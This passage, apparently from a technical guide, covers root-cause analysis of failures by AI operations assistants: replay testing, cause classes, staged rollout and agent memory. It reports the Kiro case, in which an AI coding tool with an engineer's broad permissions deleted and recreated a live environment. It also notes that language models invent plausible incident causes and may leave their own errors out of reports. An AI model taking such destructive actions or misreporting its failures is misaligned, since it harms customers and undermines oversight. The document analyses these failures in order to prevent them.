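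The first row is essential because a system whose answers vary will sometimes get the case right without any help. Canale and Soulis (2026) measured this in *ReplayRCA*, using AI agents that had failed tasks in a simulated retailer's back office. They restored each run to the moment before a randomly chosen step, then let the agent repeat its original action and carry on. Of these uncorrected runs, 27.7% succeeded. They therefore subtract the success rate of such runs from that of the corrected ones.

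Without this comparison, a method can wrongly identify a step as the cause of a failure because a corrected run succeeded by chance. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if at least one corrected version leads to success. At the rate Canale and Soulis found, three attempts with a useless correction would produce at least one success 62% of the time.

Changing one condition at a time can also count the same improvement twice. The current guide removes 19 errors per 100 and the memory data removes 22, a total of 41, but together they remove only 30 because either change would have prevented the error in many replays. Shah handles this overlap with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each cause's effect over every order in which the changes could be made. The guide removes 19 errors if changed first and 8 if changed second, an average of 13.5. The memory data removes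 22 if added first and 11 if added second, an average of 16.5. The two averages add up to 30, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance, so the centre should treat the two causes as about equally important.

Shah has tested the method only on artificial cases with a known answer. In one case, a failure required two wrong steps. The method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 of the effect to those steps and almost none to an irrelevant third step.

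Replays can also show when the AI system settled on its mistake. The engineer restarts the investigation from successive points, each time keeping everything before that point. Restarting early also repeats all the later choices, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which restarting still changes the outcome. If restarts from just before the AI system interprets the empty memory query often succeed, and restarts from just after it hardly ever do, the investigation went wrong when the system misread that query.

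### What replay cannot show

**The model may have changed.** Canale and Soulis point out that a centre can keep a fixed copy of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, but not of a hosted model. If today's hosted model gets case 3127 right 20 times out of 20, the vendor may have improved it since the incident. Even if the model hasn't changed, 20 correct replays are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. The engineer can test for a change by replaying other cases from the same week and comparing the answers with the stored ones.

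**The data may have changed.** A replay must use the stored documents rather than the live knowledge base, which may now contain the answer. The restored memory data may also be more complete than what a working collector would have delivered, because engineers rebuilt it from logs on the payment servers.

**In a replay, the AI system may run a query that it did not run during the incident.** The decision record will not contain the result. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem because they could restore their simulated shop exactly. When *CausalFlow* cannot re-execute a step, it predicts what would have followed, but a prediction is weak evidence about a real incident. The centre should save all telemetry from the affected hour and list any replay that needs other data as undecided.

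A change that repairs a failed run may not address the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step can repair the run.

Replay also leaves out the operator, so the centre has to show the same advice to other people to find out whether they would have accepted it.

### Sorting the causes

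Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of AI agent incidents into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, contextual factors from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors from how the agent handled that task, those tools and that information. This framework describes the agent, so an operations centre's review also has to cover the operator's screen and working conditions. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, in *Behind Human Error*, treat flaws in how computers present information as "latent failures", which can exist for a long time without causing an accident.

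The invented centre uses six classes:

| Class | Question | Finding in case 3127 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Did the AI system lack a record that would have changed its answer? | No memory data; restoring it cut errors from 31 to 9 | Known |
| Outdated knowledge | Did it rely on something no longer true? | The guide had been wrong since 2 March | Known |
| Faulty inference | Did its conclusion go beyond its evidence? | It took an empty query as a sign of health | Known |
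| Misleading display | Did the screen hide or overstate something? | "86%" was prominent and the empty query hidden | Potential |
| Excessive permission | Could one person or system do too much alone? | One operator could restart the checkout with payments in progress | Known, for the double charges |
| Staffing and time pressure | Was there time and help to check the advice? | The operator had five cases open | Potential |

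According to Sidhu and colleagues, the labels "known" and "potential" come from a scheme used in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. With these labels, a plausible guess is less likely to be mistaken for a fact when someone copies the table. Sidhu and colleagues also note that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently because the categories overlap. Two reviewers should therefore classify each case separately and discuss their differences, since both may be right if, for example, one chooses "outdated knowledge" and the other "faulty inference".

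The reviewers then ask why each cause was there. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DEV Community's write-up of a talk by AWS engineers, describes how they do this with the "five whys", repeatedly asking why, but as a tree instead of a single chain. A chain would lead from the guide back to 2 March, when engineers changed the checkout and nobody told the procedures manager, and stop there. A tree has a second branch for the collector. The release restarted the payment servers but not the collector on them, and there was no alarm for a silent collector. A third branch leads from the two-minute decision to last week's restart, which seemed to have worked.

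No single branch explains the failure. With a current guide, the AI system would still have made the error in about 12% of replays. Causes also combine inside a model. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI update of April 2025 that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, did harm in combination.

Every action from the review gets one named owner, a deadline and a result that would show it has worked. Instead of "Improve the guide", the review records "The procedures manager corrects the restart guide by Friday, and the AI platform engineer confirms with 100 replays that errors have fallen". AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* also asks teams to establish why existing tests missed the problem and to add a test for it, so the centre adds case 3127 to its planted cases.

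### The Kiro outage, December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI tools had been involved in at least two outages at AWS. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the larger one happened in mid-December, when engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool that can act on its own, change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

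According to the report, as relayed in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also reportedly made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

Amazon published a rebuttal describing an "extremely limited event" that affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. GeekWire gives this defence as "user error, not AI error" and notes that the Financial Times had already included it. The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had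 "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the involvement of AI tools was "a coincidence".

Amazon and the employees also disagree about where the second outage happened. Employees linked it to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

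After the December outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training.

At least three conditions had to coincide for Kiro to cause the outage: the engineer's role allowed the deletion, Kiro selected it, and nobody else had to approve it. "User error" describes the first condition and "AI error" the second, so neither label would have led anyone to the best-known remedy, peer review, which addresses the third.

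Amazon's argument is strong because limits on permissions protect a live system from careless people and faulty scripts as well as from AI tools. Gizmodo replies that a person could have made the same error, but an AI agent did. Whether this matters depends on how often Kiro would delete a live environment compared with an engineer who had the same permissions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could test this by running Kiro 100 times on the same task in a copy of the environment and asking a group of engineers how they would do it.

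Under the invented centre's classes, excessive permission is a known cause because Amazon confirms it. Faulty inference is only a potential cause because Kiro's reasons for the deletion are not public. Pressure on staff is also only a potential cause. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the company has a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, but nothing connects the target to this outage.

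The Decoder finds the new safeguards hard to reconcile with a simple user error, but the two are compatible because peer review is a common defence against human mistakes. The safeguards do show, however, that the fault was larger than one engineer's. AWS's own guidance warns against finding only human error and then providing no training or automation to prevent it. By that standard, AWS's response was better than its explanation that the cause was user error. A more useful finding would be that one engineer's role allowed an AI tool to delete a live environment without a second approval. The owner of the access rules would then know what to change, and someone could test afterwards whether the deletion is still possible.

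### Blame and accountability

In the systems view, accidents come more from the way an organisation works than from the person who acted last. Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, argues that complex systems have so many defences that an accident requires several faults together. Each fault is necessary but not sufficient on its own, so calling one of them the root cause reflects a need to blame something. Cook also describes every action by an operator as a gamble under uncertainty. This includes restarts that work, although these are not reviewed.

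Investigators using CAST, Nancy Leveson's method of accident analysis, look beyond the operator to the rules and managers that should have controlled the danger. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns that the idea of a root cause gives an "illusion of control". If investigators stop at operator error or a technical fault, they fix the symptoms and the same accident happens again. In case 3127, they would retrain the operator, but the next change to the checkout would make another guide wrong.

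Single-cause explanations remain popular for reasons that have little to do with evidence. *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*, a post on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, observes that single causes are easy to blame on an inattentive person, and that engineers who are uncomfortable with failure want the inquiry to end. Reason (1997) adds that responses such as "blame and train" relieve an organisation's anxiety by letting it be seen to act.

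Blameless reviews, in which people can describe what they did without risking punishment, are useful because they produce better information. The centre got its first hint of earlier cases from the operator's candid entry, "same as last week". Even the name of a review process can discourage candour. AWS calls its process Correction of Error, and Surfing Complexity's *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"* (2025) objects to the term. The term invites people to look for whoever made the error.

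There is also a good case for individual accountability. The operator is the last check on the AI system's advice, and this check does little if nobody feels responsible for the result. If every failure is attributed to a dozen contributing conditions, managers may find it convenient to blame "the system", although they decided on the staffing and the permissions. Customers whom the centre charged twice can reasonably expect a particular person to answer for it. And an engineer who knowingly disables a confirmation step or falsifies a decision record has not made the kind of honest mistake under uncertainty that Cook has in mind.

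Cook's claim that the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice also fits AI systems badly, because an AI system can repeat an error for as long as its cause remains. The old restart guide, for example, contributed to at least 42 wrong recommendations. Cook argues that remedies aimed at the last link in the causal chain do little good because the underlying faults keep changing, but when an AI system can repeat the same error, even a narrow repair is worthwhile.

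The two views differ most over what to do about the operator. The centre can collect evidence on this by giving the other eleven operators a disguised version of case 3127, with different service names but the same display, among their usual exercises. If five of them accept the restart, punishing one person would achieve nothing. If none does, the centre should look at the original operator's training and workload that night. Even then, up to 24% of similar operators might accept the advice, so eleven refusals would not prove that the original operator was careless.

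The invented centre therefore keeps the review separate from discipline, so the review imposes no penalties. If reviewers find that someone knowingly broke a rule, the chair refers the matter to a separate procedure, whose conditions staff have seen in advance. Each owner is personally accountable for their repair and reports on it by the deadline. Managers share this accountability, and the head of operations answers for any repairs that are late.

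### Reviews drafted by AI

A review takes hours to write, and much of the work is copying times and events from logs. AWS claims that generative AI can save time and resources on its Correction of Error documents. AWS also sells the service it recommends for this, so a centre should measure the saving itself and include the time spent checking. Suppose a report takes six hours to write by hand. If an AI draft contains 70 factual statements and each takes three minutes to check against the records, checking them all takes three and a half hours. The saving is at most two and a half hours, and a reviewer who wants to save more has to skip some checks.

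These checks matter because a wrong draft can read like a good one. Tran and colleagues had language models infer causes from incident reports, and found that the models often left out technical details, repeated the input or invented plausible causes. In one example, a model correctly said that file uploads had failed but attributed this to a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem. The real cause was a configuration change in a system that distributes traffic. The answer still scored well on automatic measures that count words shared with the correct answer.

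Models do somewhat better with a complete record of the failure. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full transcripts of 62 failed runs and asked each for one corrective action. The best, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the uncorrected replays, though its lead over the other models could be chance. For five of the runs, no model's correction worked. When asked twice about the same failures, GPT-6 Luna chose the same step only 74% of the time. A single AI diagnosis of an incident is therefore weak evidence, so the centre should at least ask several times and check whether the answers agree.

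A model that explains failures well may be less effective at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it reviewed the whole run afterwards, but only 30.6 points when it had to step in during the run. The other three models tested both ways showed no significant difference between the two.

A single word in a summary can change the apparent cause of an incident. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) contains an AI-generated account in which Kiro, the coding tool, made "unauthorized changes". According to the Financial Times' sources, the engineers had allowed Kiro to make them. A reader of the summary would look for a way to stop the tool from acting without permission, when the known problem was that the engineers and their tools had too many permissions.

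The risk is greater when an AI system summarises its own failure, even if it has no motive to protect itself. If the system in case 3127 drafted the report, it could easily misread the empty query again and leave it out of the timeline. The platform team that writes the system's instructions may also prefer a version in which the operator made the mistake. Using another vendor's model reduces these risks but does not remove them, since Lu and colleagues found that different models make similar errors when they investigate in the same way.

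At the invented centre, an ordinary program copies the times, queries and actions from the decision records into the timeline. A language model may tidy the prose, but people write the findings on causes. They read the records before they see any AI summary. The centre also keeps every draft because people, too, can remove a cause, as someone reportedly did before Amazon's retail meeting.

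## Changing the model and the procedures

The review of case 3127 confirmed four causes: missing memory data, an outdated restart guide, an empty query result mistaken for a sign of health, and a permission that let one operator restart the checkout while payments were in progress. Each cause needs its own fix, and any fix can introduce new errors.

### Choosing a remedy

The table lists possible remedies for the classes of cause from the review. The times are estimates for the invented centre. A runbook is the written procedure operators follow.

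| Cause | Remedy | Time needed | What it affects | Possible side effect | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge | Correct or expire the document | Hours | Advice based on it | Copies keep the old text; expiry leaves a gap | Easy |
| Missing evidence | Add telemetry or an alarm | Days | One service | More alerts | Easy |
| Missing evidence | Change what the AI system retrieves | Days | All advice | Useful documents drop out of the results | Easy |
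| Faulty inference | Change the prompt | Minutes, plus weeks of testing | All advice | Sound advice becomes wrong | Easy |
| Faulty inference | Raise the confidence threshold for showing advice | Minutes, plus testing | Low-confidence advice | Operators get less help with hard cases | Easy |
| Faulty inference | Retrain the model | Weeks or months | All advice | New errors in unrelated cases | Only with a copy of the old model |
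| Misleading display | Redesign it | Weeks | All operators | Slower decisions at first | Operators have to relearn it |
| Excessive permission | Narrow it | Hours | Everyone in that role | Urgent repairs take longer | Easy |
| Time pressure | Rewrite the runbook | Days | Operators who use it | People skip steps in a longer runbook | Easy |
| Time pressure | Add staff to busy shifts | Months | Those shifts | Higher costs | Slow |

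A quick change can have a wide effect. An engineer can add a sentence to the prompt in a minute, but that sentence then applies to all 1,000 recommendations a week. Requiring a second person to confirm a checkout restart while payments are waiting affects far fewer cases, and it limits the harm from any wrong diagnosis, including kinds that nobody has seen yet.

The restart guide needs to be corrected, because blocking it can limit the harm but doesn't supply the right information. *StateWise* (2026) tested this on 150 tasks in which one record in an AI agent's memory was correct, corrupted or missing. The corrupted record made the agent perform worse and take unsafe actions. Removing the record reduced the harm, but the agent then lacked information it needed, so its results stayed much closer to those with the corrupted record than to those with the correct one.

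Expiry dates can catch old documents that nobody has reported. Agrawal and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Incident Memory*, give different kinds of knowledge different half-lives, from five years for the structure of a system to seven days for notes on one incident. In a controlled test, their system returned no outdated facts, while an ordinary wiki-style store returned them 36% of the time. But age is only a rough sign that a guide is wrong, because a correct guide of the same age loses just as much weight. By the night of case 3127, the restart guide had gone 14 months without a check. It would have kept two-thirds of its weight with a two-year half-life, and less than 4% with a 90-day half-life.

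The guide became wrong on 2 March, when engineers changed the checkout, so it makes sense for a document's owner to review it whenever a service it covers changes. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes its own repair instructions and marks them for review when a code change removes or renames something they mention. That rule could have missed the 2 March change, which altered the checkout's behaviour and may not have renamed anything. Reviewing the guides after every checkout release would catch such changes, though some of the reviews would be unnecessary.

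### When retraining is the wrong answer

Retraining adjusts the model using new examples, so it doesn't fix faults outside the model, such as an outdated guide or a collector that has stopped sending data. A retrained model would still receive the old guide and the empty query results. Even if it learned the current checkout rule from examples, the rule would have no title, owner or date, so nobody could look it up and edit it after the next change to the checkout.

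Retraining also needs many verified examples. The look-back at the invented centre produced 78, all about one kind of advice. A model trained on them might become less likely to recommend any restart, although 36 of the 78 recommendations were right. Retraining is worth considering when the same error appears across many services and documents, when changes to prompts and checks have failed, and when the centre has hundreds of confirmed cases plus others set aside for testing.

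Changes outside the model can greatly improve accuracy. Lu and colleagues raised accuracy in every combination they tested by adding checks, without retraining any model. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes OpsHarness, a set of instructions and knowledge about a company's telemetry that a general-purpose agent uses during diagnosis. On one company's data, the first cause the agent named was correct in an average of 74% of cases with OpsHarness and 24% without it, across six combinations of agent and model.

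A centre whose vendor owns the model can still change its own documents, telemetry, prompt, permissions and display. It can also put a check outside the model, such as a program that withholds restart advice when a query it depends on returned no data. Unlike a prompt, the program works every time, but it can only block bad advice and cannot produce a better diagnosis. If the model keeps failing on one type of case, the centre can send those cases to another model or back to operators.

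The centre should also give the vendor examples of the failure and ask for a correction, but keep about half of its test cases to itself. A vendor that trains on all of them could pass every test without fixing the general fault.

### Testing a fix in stages

Correcting the restart guide was not enough. The error still occurred in 12 of 100 replays with the current guide, and another collector will eventually fail. The AI platform engineer therefore drafts prompt version 19, which adds the sentence already tried in the replays: "An empty query means unknown."

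Zhao and colleagues arrange the ways of testing such a change on an evaluation ladder, which rises from stored data through replays of production incidents, a sandbox (a separate test system) and shadow mode to a canary release. A claim about an AI system must not go beyond the highest rung on which it has been tested, and testing on a higher rung does not replace testing on the lower ones. The invented centre skips the sandbox because its AI system changes nothing, and it adds full release, which is not on the ladder.

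| Stage | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | The fix works on the original error and its variants | Whether it harms cases that the test leaves out |
| Replay of past cases | Whether old advice gets better or worse | How the system handles new kinds of fault |
| Shadow mode | How the system handles current live cases | Whether operators would follow the advice and the service would recover |
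| Canary release | The effect on operators and the service, on a small scale | The rate of rare failures |
| Full release | The results across all shifts | What would have happened without the change |

### Turning the incident into a test

A regression test is a stored case that the AI system must pass again after every change. The test for case 3127 contains the original telemetry, the current guide and the empty memory query. The AI system passes if it does not recommend restarting the checkout and lists the payment service as a possible cause. Either requesting the missing data or proposing a rollback of release 4.2 would be acceptable.

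One case is too little, since a rule can suit it perfectly and be wrong elsewhere. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, found that lessons drawn from one task often helped with similar tasks but did harm in tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons did more of this harm than specific ones. They therefore treat each lesson as a hypothesis, which states when it applies, what should change and how to check the result. An AI agent keeps the lesson only if it passes three kinds of test, which the invented centre copies:

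| Question | Variant of case 3127 | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule help in similar cases? | The refund service fails and its processor data is missing | Keep the refund service as a suspect |
| Does the rule help in similar cases? | Half of the payment service's memory data is missing | Keep the payment service as a suspect |
| Does the rule go too far? | An error log is empty because there were no errors | Treat the empty log as evidence of health |
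| Does the rule go too far? | Memory data is missing, but a crash report identifies another service | Name the other service |
| Does it damage what already worked? | A sale overloads the checkout | Recommend relieving the checkout |

Such tests reduce the risk but do not remove it. On benchmarks of web, app and tool use, 3.6% of the lessons that Tang and colleagues let their agent keep were still harmful.

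### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose version 19 passes the original test 20 times in a row. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean runs in a row | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
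| 299 | 1% |

Twenty clean runs do not even show that the new sentence helps. The error rate without it was about 12%, so all 20 runs would be clean about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, which cost $78 at 26 cents each. If one of them fails, the centre needs 473 runs with no further failure.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Three hundred replays of case 3127 provide a lot of evidence about that case but little about other cases with missing data. Ten replays of each of 30 variants are better, but replays of the same variant tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 300 runs provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones, so the highest plausible rate is about 5%, and adding variants helps more than adding replays.

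### A fix that breaks more than it repairs

The engineer then runs versions 18 and 19 on 200 past cases with confirmed causes, most of them difficult faults. Each version gets five attempts at each case and must be right at least four times.

| | Version 19 right | Version 19 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Version 18 right | 148 | 12 |
| Version 18 wrong | 10 | 30 |

Version 19 fixes 10 cases and breaks 12, so the number of correct answers falls from 160 to 158. A team that had tested only case 3127 would have released it as a success. The difference could easily be chance, so the result does not prove that version 19 is worse, but it gives the centre no reason to release it.

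The total also doesn't show why version 19 broke 12 cases. In ten of them, an error log was empty because there had been no errors, but version 19 did not rule out the healthy service. The engineer narrows the rule in version 20: "An empty query means unknown unless the collector was sending data at the time." On the same 200 cases, version 20 still repairs ten and breaks only two.

This result is biased in favour of the new rule, because the engineer wrote it after reading these cases. Tang and colleagues require fresh cases for the final decision whenever someone has narrowed a lesson in this way. On another 200 cases, version 20 repairs nine and breaks one. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

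Someone still has to read the one case that version 20 broke. If the new version now recommends a rollback that would destroy payment records, the nine restart recommendations it fixed do not make up for that.

### Shadow mode, canary and full release

For two weeks, version 20 runs in shadow mode on the same 2,000 live cases as version 18. Reviewers need to check only the 30 cases where the two versions give different advice, which takes seven and a half hours. Version 20 is right in 16 of these cases, version 18 is right in six, and both are wrong in eight. If version 18 is wrong in 4% of all cases, version 20 is wrong in 3.5%. Reviewers who check only the disagreements will miss cases where both versions give the same wrong advice.

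Two weeks in shadow mode provide less evidence about the fault the centre set out to fix, because decisive data is missing in only about ten live cases a week. Even if version 20 handles all 20 such cases from those two weeks correctly, its failure rate in cases of this kind could still be as high as 14%. Collecting 300 cases would take 30 weeks, so most of the evidence for the fix has to come from the stored variants.

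In the canary release, operators receive version 20's advice in 100 randomly chosen cases a week and version 18's in the rest. The centre chooses cases at random because a single volunteer shift may have easier cases or more experienced staff. It returns to version 18 at once if version 20 causes a failure of severity 4. It also audits all 100 cases, using the alarms from its ordinary weekly audit. The canary should last four weeks, because the weekly alarm alone would probably miss a doubled error rate.

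Even then, version 20 would give only about 14 wrong recommendations in 400 cases, too few to measure the operators' catch rate. The planted cases in training sessions are better for this.

After full release, every operator gets version 20, so there is no longer a group to compare it with. If payments recover faster the next month, the faults may have been easier to fix. The centre can keep version 18 running in shadow mode for another month to compare the two versions' advice and switch back quickly if necessary.

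### Raising and lowering authority

After good test results, a centre may be tempted to let its AI system act alone. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and automatically testable. At the invented centre, restarting a stopped telemetry collector meets these criteria, but restarting the checkout does not because it can charge customers twice.

Bilal and colleagues propose a contract for each level of authority, setting out the permitted tools, the evidence required, the checks that the AI system cannot bypass, the limits on use, and the duties for rollout, rollback and audit. A contract for collectors could allow the AI system one command, which can only restart collectors. The system could use it only when a collector has sent no data for five minutes but its service still responds, and at most twice an hour. If data does not arrive within two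 minutes of a restart, the system would page a person.

At first, the AI system proposes each restart of a stopped collector and an operator approves it. After 59 restarts without a mistake, the centre can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% go wrong, which is acceptable for an action that does little harm. At ten stopped collectors a week, this takes six weeks. The system then restarts collectors without approval on a few services, as a canary release, before it may do so on all of them. Its record with restarts is not evidence for giving it authority over payments.

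Zhao and colleagues regard such a promotion as a reversible decision about operations rather than a lasting property of the model. They would withdraw it when the evidence, the tools or the conditions of use change materially. The invented centre combines this rule with their grounds for a return to shadow mode, mentioned earlier, in five triggers:

- The AI system tries to act without the required evidence or outside its list of actions.
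- The share of queries that return no data doubles.
- The vendor or the centre changes the model, a tool or a data format.
- An audit alarm goes off.
- The score on planted cases falls by more than its normal variation.

The shift lead can lower the model's authority immediately and without proof, but raising it again requires new replays and a new canary release. Only the affected type of action or advice has to return to shadow mode. If one service changes its log format, for example, advice about the other services can stay visible.

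### Narya's fifteen months in production

The best evidence for an AI system that acts on a live service comes from Narya, which does not use a language model. *Deoxys* (2024) describes it as a system in Microsoft's Azure cloud that acts before an expected failure. It chooses among actions with a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and gradually favours those that work best.

Narya protects virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Zhao and colleagues report that its developers ran nine experiments in production and measured the outcomes over fifteen months. Narya is the only system in Zhao and colleagues' review with their highest grade of evidence, a controlled comparison in live production that measures both recovery and harm.

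They say this evidence is strong because Narya's task was narrow. The system had a small set of preventive actions, and software could measure the outcomes automatically. Restarting collectors at the invented centre is a similarly narrow task. Diagnosing an unfamiliar payment fault is very different, because the possible answers are open-ended and reviewers may need a day to work out which was right.

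*Deoxys* warns that methods such as Narya's, which learn on a live service, know little at first and may make the service worse while they learn. It also criticises Narya for ignoring differences between machines. The paper presents a rival system that learns from past data, so its developers had an interest in stressing these faults. The objection to experimenting on customers is still sound, and a bandit therefore suits actions whose worst result is mild.

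### Whether AI systems learn from incidents

Zhao and colleagues say a system has learned from an incident only when a verified outcome changes how it later observes, investigates or acts. Retrieving an old incident is not enough. They would judge learning by whether a later incident becomes easier to resolve. By August 2026, they had found no evaluation of learning for any of the 22 language-model systems in their audit, and no study in which a fault took less effort to resolve when it recurred.

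Some systems learn from past incidents, but the evidence does not show that they reduce the effort of resolving repeated faults. *OpsMem* (2026) processed 120 incidents in sequence and added experience to its memory after each one. With one model, it got nine more diagnoses exactly right than a version with a fixed memory, five of them in the last 30 incidents. This gain is small and concerns only accuracy. *OpsMem* calls the added experience validated, whereas Zhao and colleagues say that its updates follow the investigation rather than a verified outcome. *Leveraging Resolved Incident History for LLM-Assisted Software Bug Diagnosis* (2026) describes an agent that has used a memory of solved cases to administer a live research data service for over six months, which shows that such a memory is practical.

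The study by Li and colleagues, published in October 2026, is a counter-example. After each incident, their system writes a playbook for recognising and repairing the fault, and a small program, called a detector, that checks the live service and suggests matching playbooks. The researchers let the system learn from 50 incidents, froze its memory and gave it 30 new incidents with the same types of fault but different details. The system's median time to resolution was 282 seconds, compared with 584 seconds for the same agent without memory, and it processed 2.2 million tokens of text instead of 5.4 million.

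With memory, the system was faster but no more successful. It correctly diagnosed and repaired 60% of these incidents, compared with 63.3% without memory, a difference of one incident. Timing stopped when the agent declared an incident resolved, so the times do not measure full recovery. The faults were also artificial and occurred in test applications.

The memory did little harm on unfamiliar faults. Detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks in nine of the 30 incidents, and the agent examined and rejected them. Success rates and times were similar to those without memory, although the agent used about 18% more tokens. A centre can reasonably hope that memory will speed up work on repeated faults, but there is no evidence yet from production.

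### How learning goes wrong

A memory can also make an AI system much worse. In another experiment, Li and colleagues gave agents a stream of 200 incidents. The agent without memory fully solved 62.7% of them, while an agent that searched the stored histories of past incidents for itself fully solved only 31.8%. Once an old case looked relevant, this second agent tended to pursue that case's explanation even when later evidence supported a different one, much as the operator in case 3127 did with "same as last week".

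Unverified summaries add to this problem, because a success that came from luck can be mistaken for a useful lesson. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites several studies that observe or argue that errors, noise and luck can enter the lessons agents write for themselves. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs after researchers added errors to its initial memory.

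Deleting a wrong lesson may not be enough. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule shapes an agent's actions, the agent stores a record of those actions, and it later derives the same rule from the record. They propose keeping only the records and outcomes, and writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. This approach had the highest success rate in most of their tests, which covered simulated household tasks, shopping and science exercises.

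Their advice seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that agents did better with stored playbooks than with raw histories. The main difference is probably that a detector and the agent both check a playbook against the live service before using it. A centre can combine the two ideas by keeping its decision records as the permanent source, storing only rules that have passed tests, and linking each rule to the cases it came from. If one of those cases turns out to be wrong, staff can find every rule that depends on it.

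In a software project described in *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), only 59 of 154 captured decisions and 47 of 186 recorded dead ends passed review before storage.

The invented centre should train its AI system only on cases whose outcome a reviewer has confirmed. If it trained the system to avoid whatever operators reject, three in four of the 100 weekly overrides would teach it to avoid sound advice. The 900 accepted recommendations are more reliable examples, but they still include 15 errors that operators found convincing. Checking all 100 overrides at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours a week.

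Tests lose their value once staff use them to shape the system. Even if staff keep the answers out of the knowledge base, an engineer may keep rewording the prompt until it passes. If each useless wording has an 8% chance of passing 20 runs by luck, an engineer who tries ten has a 57% chance of finding one that passes. *AOI* (2026) turned 37 failed diagnostic runs, 43% of its benchmark, into corrected guidance and reports that its average score rose by 4.8%. A centre that does the same should measure the gain on cases that were not used to write the guidance.

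Rules also accumulate. If every review adds one rule to the prompt, after 40 reviews there are 780 pairs of rules that could conflict. Li and colleagues point out that deleting rules nobody has used lately would be a mistake, because instructions for a rare fault are the hardest to work out again. The centre can instead remove one rule at a time and rerun the tests. If no test fails, the rule is either unnecessary or untested, and its owner has to decide which.

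The simplest failure is that nobody carries out the repair. AWS lists this as a common problem: teams file their reviews but never use them to change runbooks or systems. Giving each action an owner and a deadline helps, but the owner can still close it without checking that it worked. For example, an owner can correctly record that a guide was updated while the AI system continues to retrieve an old copy.

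### Measuring whether the changes work

The invented centre tracks four figures every quarter:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Repeats of a known error per 100 cases in which it could have happened | Zero means little if such cases were rare |
| Catch rate | From the planted cases in training sessions | It rises if operators reject everything |
| Time to detection | From the first wrong recommendation to the first report of it | Failures that nobody has found are missing |
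| Actions verified | Share of due actions whose result someone other than the owner has tested | Many easy actions can hide a difficult one |

Measuring recurrence requires counting the cases where the error could have occurred as well as the repeats. If the centre sees no repeat of the empty-query error in a quarter with 130 cases where it could have occurred, the true rate is probably below about 2.3%. With only five such cases, it could be as high as 45%.

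Time to detection depends heavily on when counting starts. In their benchmark, Tian and colleagues count from the moment they inject a fault, but a live centre cannot know at the time that a fault has begun. The slow checkout in case 3127 took 30 minutes to detect, counted from the release. The faulty restart advice took more than six months, counted from the change to the checkout on 2 March. The centre could work out the second figure only after the look-back, so it should correct its figures whenever a look-back finds an earlier start.

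The centre measures actions by their results instead of by closed tickets. Suppose 24 actions were due in a quarter, their owners closed 20, and tests confirmed 13. Then 83% of the actions were completed, but only 54% were verified. The head of operations has to explain the 11 unverified actions, starting with any that concern a severity 4 failure.
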